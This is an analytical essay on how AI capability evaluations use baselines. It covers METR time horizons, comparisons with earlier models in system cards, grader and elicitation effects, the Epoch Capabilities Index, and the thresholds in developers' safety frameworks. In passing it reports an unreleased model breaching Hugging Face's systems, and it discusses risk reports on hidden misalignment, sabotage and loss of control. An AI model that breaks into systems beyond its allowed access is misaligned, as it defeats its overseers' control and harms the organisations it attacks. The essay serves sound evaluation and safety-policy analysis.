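probability of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half, so a model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*. If the people had all taken twice as long, every model's horizon would double, so the horizons are only as accurate as the human times.

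To measure how long tasks take humans, METR hired software engineers, machine-learning specialists and cybersecurity specialists with an average of about five years' experience. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts only, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a time of two hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a task typically has about four human attempts.

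The rules on AI use differed between task sets. In HCAST, the largest set, contractors could not use AI tools, and METR recorded their screens and threw out attempts that broke the rule. In RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks, people could use AI. METR assigned each of these tasks a length of eight hours and required models to match the average score of people who had worked for about that long. If AI raised those people's scores, as Kwa and colleagues think it may have, it also raised the standard that models had to meet.

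Allowing AI more widely would make the human times unstable. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that people with AI would finish sooner, so the same model would appear to have a shorter horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. In a pilot where participants tried to make a program for training AI run faster, those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If evaluators updated the human times with every release, models could keep improving without their measured horizons getting longer.

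METR mostly avoids this by keeping the old unaided times. But it needs new unaided times for new tasks, and it has already had trouble finding developers who will work without AI. Recruiting is harder for long tasks, because someone has to do days of unaided work on an artificial problem.

As a result, experts guessed many of the times, including those for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of the task suite that METR released in January 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) could use only 96 of the 162 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench because it needed measured times.

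Leaving out failed human attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, because slow people often give up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that taking failures into account would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because its payment scheme encouraged contractors to abandon a hard task for one where they expected to earn more, and models don't fail for that reason. When METR measured the contractors the same way as the models, their horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though they could earn money for up to eight hours on a task.

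### What revisions did to the time horizons

The January 2026 revision shows how much changing the baseline can change the apparent ability of the same model. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, of which 26 got a new human time. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
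| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, so revised human times may explain only a small part of them. The new estimates also fall within the old margins of error. But because the estimates dropped for older models and rose for newer ones, progress since 2023 now looks faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

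Comparing models across versions of the tasks would be a mistake. Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5 on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. Taking GPT-5's figure from an old chart and Opus 4.5's from a new one would give a ratio of 2.3.

The revision increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. The longest tasks best distinguish the strongest models, so the part of the scale that matters most for new models is now based largely on estimated human times.

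In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' horizons by less. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that adds tasks estimated to take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

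The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally cancels out of the trend, but one that affects mostly long tasks would distort it. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, those tasks would look too short, and recent models would look weaker than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the published data.

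### Finished work as a reference

Evaluators can also keep the work people produced and compare each new model's work with it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Judges decide whether each agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out, the best agent reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

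Since the professionals' files stay the same, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% cannot come from people losing skill, and changes in search engines cannot affect the human side of the comparison. New judges can also reassess stored work by different criteria, which they cannot do with a stored score such as the virologists' 22%.

But the files show what a professional delivered at the time, and many freelancers now work with AI. If a designer can use the same tools as the agent and correct its mistakes, the designer's new work may be better than both the agent's and the stored version. So 41.3% is not the share of today's freelance projects that clients should give to an agent. Clients also care about price and speed, and may now ask for different things than before.

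Judges can change too. They compare two pieces of work, so much of the effect would cancel if they became stricter about everything, but not if they learned to spot faults typical of AI or came to prefer its style. An evaluator could test for this by giving today's judges some of the agents' work from 2025, along with the professional versions, without saying when either was made. If the judges now accept many more of the old results, part of the rise comes from a change in the judges.

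## What is lost when each model is compared with the one before it?

For many releases, developers test without human participants and compare the new model's scores with an earlier model's. This is quick and cheap because a computer can put the same questions to both models, whereas an uplift trial needs new participants every time. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues imagined reviewers asking why a study hadn't also tried some other model, and answered that such a study is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run".

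Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the UK and US governments' AI Safety Institutes tested it and compared it with the earlier version. Such a test can show what an upgrade added, but any conclusion about whether the upgraded model is safe also depends on what evaluators had established about the earlier one.

### Carrying a conclusion over

In May 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 without running uplift trials or expert red-teaming (sessions in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model) for chemical and biological risks. It ran only automated tests, because the model was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which had gone through the full set of tests in April. The system card's argument about new kinds of weapon has four steps, the third of them unstated:

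1. Mythos Preview could not replace the rare specialists that a team would need to develop such a weapon.
2. Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview at the relevant tasks.
3. A model that is no more capable gives no more uplift.
4. Therefore Opus 4.8 cannot replace those specialists either.

The evidence for step 2 is fairly good. The table gives some of the scores, where higher is better.

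| Automated test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Long virology task, start to finish | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Designing RNA sequences, median design | 6.84 | 8.98 |
| Predicting how RNA sequences perform, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| The same, top sequences only | −0.029 | 0.214 |

On nine general life-science tests, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview once, tied once and did worse seven times. The RNA prediction task was an exception, and Anthropic responded by adding the measure in the last row. It reasoned, sensibly, that a laboratory would make only the most promising sequences. But a developer that adds a measure after an unwelcome result has more freedom to reach the conclusion it expected. Anthropic also had no human scores on the new measure.

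Step 1 is less certain than the word "established" suggests. Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but was unsure how much it would speed up people who could. Its evidence from human participants included the trial with 28 biologists. The Opus 4.8 card repeats both the judgement and the uncertainty. It adds that early results from new tests gave the company somewhat more confidence, but no new participants used the model.

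Step 3 can fail even when the scores are right. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's most capable model on general release, so many more people could use it than Mythos Preview. If both models give each user the same uplift, Opus 4.8 gives more in total. Anthropic recognised that wider access matters for the risk of a model acting against its users' interests, and analysed two additional ways that general release could lead to harm. For biological misuse, it relied on filters and other safeguards, which it applied whether or not the model had crossed its lower threshold for known weapons.

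I think the conclusion about new weapons probably does carry over, because the comparison was with a stronger model.

The inference is weaker when the earlier model is less capable. The comparison then measures only the difference between the two models, and the new model may do things that nobody tested in the old one.

The card's argument about AI research also relies on a finding that may have been out of date. Anthropic had found that AI was not yet doubling its pace of progress and that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its research staff. Because Opus 4.8 was weaker, the company wrote that both conclusions "carry over directly", and it ran no new staff survey. It did collect fresh examples of the model's mistakes from about 5,600 sessions of internal use, which bear on whether the model could replace staff. But the finding about pace described the company at a particular time.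 The pace could have risen after April simply because staff got better at using Mythos Preview, however weak the next model was. By November, METR judged that it had roughly doubled.

A model card that relies on an earlier conclusion also relies on the argument for it, including any weaknesses. The Opus 4.8 card refers to the risk report that Anthropic published in February. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's criticism concerned the quality of the argument, so the risk may still have been low, but showing that a new model is similar does not fix the argument.

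### Other comparisons in 2026

Anthropic also used two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, as an upper limit on capability when it chose cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5. It gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to theirs. This is a cautious use of the comparison, provided the safeguards worked for the stronger models.

The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, compares the model with a weaker predecessor. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5, although the new model was its most capable yet. For cybersecurity, it widened the safety margin because capabilities had increased. The card also describes the model's effect on the speed of AI research as "in line with current trends". A trend is a poor baseline for a safety decision, because a model that stays on a steep trend can still bring the company much closer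 to a limit.

A model's similarity to earlier ones can also support claims about its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's current models. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The report lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which is the main way such an argument could fail.

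For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did run an exercise with human teams, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, about 1.8 times the 8.4 days estimated for Opus 5.5. But the teams had only 16 hours, or two working days, so the estimate implies that they worked about 7.5 times as fast as they would have without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold for new weapons, but comments that "the frog continues to boil" and asks what higher number would have crossed it.

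Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss a large change that builds up through small steps. A developer can limit this problem by naming a fixed reference model. In its account of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a promise to write a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model that clearly exceeds Claude Opus 4.5. A series of small upgrades would eventually require such a report.

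### The earlier model can change

Most people use AI models that run on a company's computers. The company can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the name. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues about planning a cybersecurity study with public models that could run code and install programming tools. The study's researchers later saw many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model, and they could no longer access the snapshot, or fixed version, they had started with.

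If an old model is changed after release so that it refuses more tasks, a new model can look better by comparison. Suppose the old model completed 40% of tasks at release but now refuses a quarter of those, so its score falls to 30%. A new model that completes 45% will appear 15 points better if evaluators retest the old one, although ability has risen by only 5 points. The 15-point figure may be right for ordinary users, who face the refusals too, but it would overstate the gain for an attacker who can get around them. Developers can avoid the problem by testing versions without safeguards, but outside researchers often can't.

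Paskov and colleagues distinguish changes that reach everyone at once from changes that reach participants unevenly. If all participants get an update on the same day, the trial still measures the effect of access to a changing system over that period. If only some get it, people in the same arm no longer receive the same treatment.

A model's name can be ambiguous even when the company announces an upgrade. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its predecessor's name. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the capability of the June 2024 version at 1.81 and the October version at 1.97, on a scale where the leading models gained about 0.55 a year. A paper that reports results for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could therefore refer to either of two models separated by about three and a half months of progress at that rate.

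Once a company retires a hosted model, outsiders can't test it on new tasks or check old results, so they have to rely on whatever scores were published. Models with downloadable weights can still be tested as long as someone keeps a copy.

### Better tools for the new model

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the work evaluators do to get its best performance. They may give it software tools, let it write out its reasoning, or let it make several attempts and keep the best, a technique called best-of-N. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N. The company thought the omission was unlikely to have hidden much ability.

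Giving a new model more attempts than an old one can greatly inflate the measured gain. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. An evaluator who gave four attempts to a new model and one to an equally capable old model would report a gain of 39 percentage points.

Usually the new model is better and the tools are better too. Here is an invented example.

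| | Tools from the old model's release | Today's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 50% | 58% |

A developer that compares the new model's score today with the old model's published score will report a gain of 18 points. Retesting the old model with today's tools reduces the gain to 6 points. The other 12 points come from tools that also improve the old model, which people may have been using for a year.

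The 6-point gain fairly measures what the new model adds today, but a small gain does not show that the new model is safe. Suppose the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 50%, and had cleared the old model at 40%. With today's tools the old model scores 52%, so it has passed the limit since its release. If the developer argued that the new model is "only slightly better than one we judged safe", it would be relying on a judgement that no longer holds.

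Anthropic's RNA test for Opus 4.8 included a fairer comparison, in which the company gave each model the same eight reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, along with more time and compute. Both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did better with this help. Using the same reports for every model keeps one from getting better help than another, although reports written by Mythos Preview may have suited that model best.

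### When the grader changes

Developers increasingly use software or another AI model to mark answers, and marking errors can reverse a comparison between models. Anthropic tested whether models could get DNA fragments past the screening that synthesis companies use. According to its grading script, Opus 4.8 succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes Mythos Preview, the stronger model, had mostly chosen a reasonable approach that the script wrongly penalised. The company noticed because the result was so implausible, but a mistake that produced a 5-point difference in the expected direction would have been much harder to spot. Anthropic doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

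Replacing a grader can hide a real improvement. Let *a* be the share of answers that are actually right, *s* the share of right answers the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then:

measured score = *s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose the old grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while a better new grader accepts 95% and 5%.

| | Answers actually right | Score from old grader | Score from new grader |
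|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| New model | 55% | 58.5% | 54.5% |

If the developer marks the new model with the new grader but copies the old model's score from last year, the score falls from 55% to 54.5%, even though the new model is better. Marking both with the new grader gives a gain of 4.5 points, close to the true 5. Marking both with the old grader gives only 3.5, because the old grader makes more mistakes, which shrinks the measured gain. These calculations assume that a grader treats both models alike, which may not be true, as the DNA test illustrates.

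### One scale for many models

Comparing models in pairs is awkward when they haven't been run on the same benchmarks. Old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and new ones are often far too hard for old models. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

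The index adapts a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, in which *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two invented benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both with an *α* of 0.1, illustrate how this links models released years apart.

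| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 model | 50% | Not tested |
| 2024 model | 88% | 12% |
| 2026 model | Not tested | 50% |

The 2024 model scored 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it about 20 points above both that benchmark's difficulty and the 2022 model. It scored 12% on the hard benchmark, which puts it about 20 points below the 2026 model. The newest model is therefore about 40 points above the oldest, although they share no benchmark. The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues originally used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

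The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted results unchanged, and so would stretching the scale while making the slopes shallower. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other number on the scale is relative to those two values, which Epoch AI says it may revisit.

The links between models become less reliable as scores approach the top of a benchmark. With an *α* of 0.1, a model that scores 50.5% on a benchmark instead of 50% is 0.2 points higher on the index, while a model that scores 99.5% instead of 99% is about 7 points higher. A few faulty questions could therefore move a model near the top by as much as half a year of progress. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores near the bottom cause the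 same problem. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks were, because few models had yet done well on them.

A saturated benchmark still helps to place old models, but to place new ones, Epoch AI needs harder benchmarks that some intermediate models have also been tested on. If those models did unusually badly on a harder benchmark, because of poor tools, for example, the error would carry over to everything they link. Ho and colleagues note that results from outside sources generally come from different software set-ups for different models, so unequal elicitation can also affect the index.

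### Current readings

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not write out their reasoning before they answer.

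A model's score can change after its release. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below the November figure. That difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. Between the two readings, Epoch AI changed its statistical method, which moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. It also refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change without the model being retested. Someone who took Astra's score from the older page and Fable 5.2's from the newer one would find a gap of 8 points instead of 5.

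A single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics, with 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern among earlier models: some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. This matters when risk conclusions rest on a general ranking, because a model can rank lower overall and still be better at the one task that a dangerous project depends on. Anthropic used its own version of the index to place Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview when it argued that its conclusions about AI research carried over.

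### Why index points are not uplift

A five-point gain on the index does not correspond to a fixed change in success rate. According to Epoch AI, moving from 145 to 150 raises the expected score from 49% to 59% on the WeirdML benchmark and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, but that is an observed relationship between two sets of model scores and may not last.

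No people take part in calculating the index, and the formula has no term for the user, the task or the comparator. The same increase in score might help a novice at a laboratory bench very little but greatly help a programmer who can run the model's code immediately.

High scores do not guarantee useful work either. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. An employee might still finish such a task sooner with one of these models than without it, but measuring that difference would require a trial with human participants.

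## Which baselines are written into danger thresholds?

A developer that has measured how a new model differs from the last one still has to decide whether the new model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. That decision depends on the wording of the developer's capability thresholds, which use different baselines at different companies.

These documents often discuss marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by counting only the tools available in 2021, while a post-AI baseline includes the AI systems already available when the developer assesses the new model.

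Suppose the yearly chance of some kind of attack was 1% before modern AI, is 3% with the models already on the market, and will be 3.2% once a new model comes out. The total risk is 3.2%. The new model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points against the post-AI baseline and 2.2 points against the pre-AI baseline. Some developers choose a baseline date in between, such as 2023, when people already had capable chatbots but much weaker ones than today's.

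### What the companies' documents compare with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which the company still listed as the latest on December 2, 2026. The table also covers Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025. Companies revise these texts often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so each row describes one dated version.

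| Document | Threshold | Comparator | Dated? | Do other AI models count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | High, biological and chemical | Tools available in 2021 | Yes | Only those of 2021 |
| Same | High, AI self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Yes | Only those of 2024 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | CBRN tier 1 | Public information or search engines | No | Unclear |
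| Same | CBRN tier 2 | Tools available in 2021 | Yes | Only those of 2021 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons | None | No | Not stated |
| Same | New chemical and biological weapons | A world with the best AI models of 2023 | Yes | Only those of 2023 |
| Same | Automated AI research | Progress without much help from AI | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Faster AI research | Historical rates of progress | No | Not stated |
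| Meta, February 2025 | Critical | Existing tools and resources | No | Not stated |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | All tracked capabilities | Currently available tools and information | No | Yes, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | CBRN and cyberattacks | Other public research or tools | No | Not stated |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

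### OpenAI's dates

OpenAI's High threshold for biology applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, improvements in other companies' models cannot reduce the measured uplift.

The same year appears in OpenAI's test for which dangers to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm without frontier AI, using only existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021"). OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one influence on its criteria. Meta's version also depends on whether existing tools and resources would be enough, but it gives no date and doesn't exclude AI. Under Meta's wording, a danger could stop being net new once another developer's model made it possible.

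A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. Researchers already had chatbots and coding assistants in 2024, so this isn't a pre-AI baseline. It is unclear how the baseline applies to people who joined OpenAI later.

One way to reach the Critical threshold for research is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

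Some thresholds have no explicit comparator. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The word "enable" implies a comparison, because a model doesn't enable what the expert could have done without it. But the threshold doesn't specify what other resources the expert has.

The newer Frontier Governance Framework uses both dated and undated baselines. A model is in CBRN tier 1 if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", or gives experts minor help. It is in tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. A model could fit both descriptions. If today's search engines, with their AI-written answers, already help novices a great deal, a chatbot might add little to them and still be far more helpful than the tools of 2021. OpenAI would presumably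 apply the higher tier, but the tier descriptions don't specify which one applies.

The framework's tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down a model, compare models with human experts. OpenAI does not specify whether those experts may use AI.

### What OpenAI changed in late 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. This was after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and after early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes tighter monitoring, alignment work and security during training, but gives no new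 thresholds or baselines.

The following month, OpenAI assessed Astra against the April 2025 wording. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers safeguards such as sandboxing, blocking and monitoring. These change how OpenAI contains its models, and none of the announced measures replaces 2021 or 2024 with another baseline year.

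The Astra decision did not depend on either year. A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. An evaluator can test for either ability without a control arm. But the meaning of "hardened" can drift too. If defenders use AI to fix flaws, a system that counted as hardened in 2025 may be an easy target by 2027 standards, and a model would have to be better at hacking to cross the same threshold.

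### Anthropic's comparators

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons uses the phrase "significantly help" but specifies no baseline for comparison. The company's general baseline of 2023 tools partly fills this gap, but an outside reviewer who had only the policy could choose tools from another year.

The threshold for new weapons is more specific. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains these terms in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs from top programmes, and the "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means in a world with "only the best AI models as of 2023".

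The same threshold describes scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons, but doesn't specify what date "currently" refers to. If other companies' models made this expertise plentiful in 2027, and laboratory equipment became the main obstacle, a new Anthropic model could still do work for which a team with 2023 models would have needed a specialist. The footnote suggests that this model would cross the threshold, but the main text could be read to exclude it because expertise would no longer be the primary barrier.

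The research threshold has changed most. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress. The second criterion requires a past rate of progress for comparison. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the standard was to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate at which AI improves.

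Version 3.4 gives no years. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed, in each case without significant AI contributions to the research. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models. If *r* is the actual rate, *e* the rate expected without AI's help, and *h* the fastest past rate, the condition is:

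*r* ≥ 2 × the larger of *e* and *h*

It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling and that progress will likely accelerate further if the trend continues. The next table shows how the two comparators combine, with the fastest past rate set at 1.

| Situation | Expected without AI's help (*e*) | Fastest past rate (*h*) | Actual rate (*r*) | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
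| AI doubles a steady pace | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| More computing power doubles the pace | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |

The case in the middle row prompted the July revision. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only kept progress steady while other sources of progress ran out, because the policy is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The company acknowledges that this has been hard to define.

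The choice of comparator matters for METR's estimates for October, which put Anthropic's pace at 2 times its earlier pace with AI and 1.2 times without it. The pace with AI is therefore double the past rate, but doubling the rate expected without AI would take 2.4 times the earlier pace. On a literal reading of version 3.4, the estimates fall short of the required doubling, although METR's margins of error are wide enough to allow the opposite result. The comparison with the past rate is also doubtful, because AI may already have been contributing during METR's reference period.

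The threshold also depends on the unit of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress then means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Taking "double" to mean twice the ninefold gain, or 18-fold, would set the threshold much too low.

Anthropic also uses its own earlier models to decide when to publish an additional risk analysis. It must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Each published analysis raises the threshold for the next, so a series of small upgrades might never trigger this rule. The company's regular risk reports, due every three to six months, reduce this problem by covering all its released models, including the small upgrades.

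### The other companies' wording

Google DeepMind's biological threshold covers uplift that leads to "additional" expected harm on a severe scale. The word "additional" implies a baseline, but the threshold does not name one. DeepMind's research threshold compares progress with historical rates but does not specify which years to use. An evaluator who included 2025 in the historical period might get a much higher baseline rate than one who stopped at 2022.

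Meta's Critical threshold applies if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has described. Because of the word "uniquely", whether a model meets the threshold can depend on what other developers have released. If two companies released equally capable models on the same day, each could argue that its model was not unique. A narrower reading would compare the model only with tools other than AI, but the phrase alone doesn't require that reading.

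Microsoft is the most explicit about using a post-AI baseline. Its framework, also called the Frontier Governance Framework, considers a model's uplift over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. That baseline rises with every capable open-weight release. Uplift is one part of a broader assessment, so a small uplift would not automatically clear a model.

Amazon's thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks refer to material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. A public chatbot is a tool in the ordinary sense, which suggests a post-AI baseline. However, when Amazon describes uplift studies, it gives internet search as an example of an existing tool. If a team used internet search as its comparator, the results could include AI answers in some countries but not in others.

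"Other AI models" can also mean several things. Open-weight and hosted models are both available to the public, but a malicious user can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, while a competitor's hosted model may refuse that user's requests. Microsoft's wording mentions open-weight models but doesn't specify how much a well-guarded hosted model should count.

### Other developers' models and the choice of safeguards

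A developer can use a baseline from a fixed date to decide whether its model has crossed a threshold and still consider competitors when it chooses safeguards. OpenAI does this in a separate section of the Preparedness Framework on marginal risk. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

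Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic may now rely partly on what it calls marginal risk analysis. This means arguing that its systems' risks are "relatively lower" given the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose, so the baseline is always post-AI.

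The policy sets conditions on such arguments. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and still goes ahead, partly because its own marginal contribution is small, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that affected its decision, and what benefits it expects. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when it adds little to them.

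An appendix sets out what the company will do in relation to competitors once it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.

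If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments leave out the case where a competitor has an equally capable model and poor safeguards. A marginal-risk argument would be most tempting in that case, since the competitor's model would already have raised the baseline. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

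### What the laws compare with

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that states their capability thresholds, but sets no threshold itself. For OpenAI, that document is the Frontier Governance Framework, so the 2021 baseline in its second CBRN tier has some legal force. A developer can change its framework, but must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

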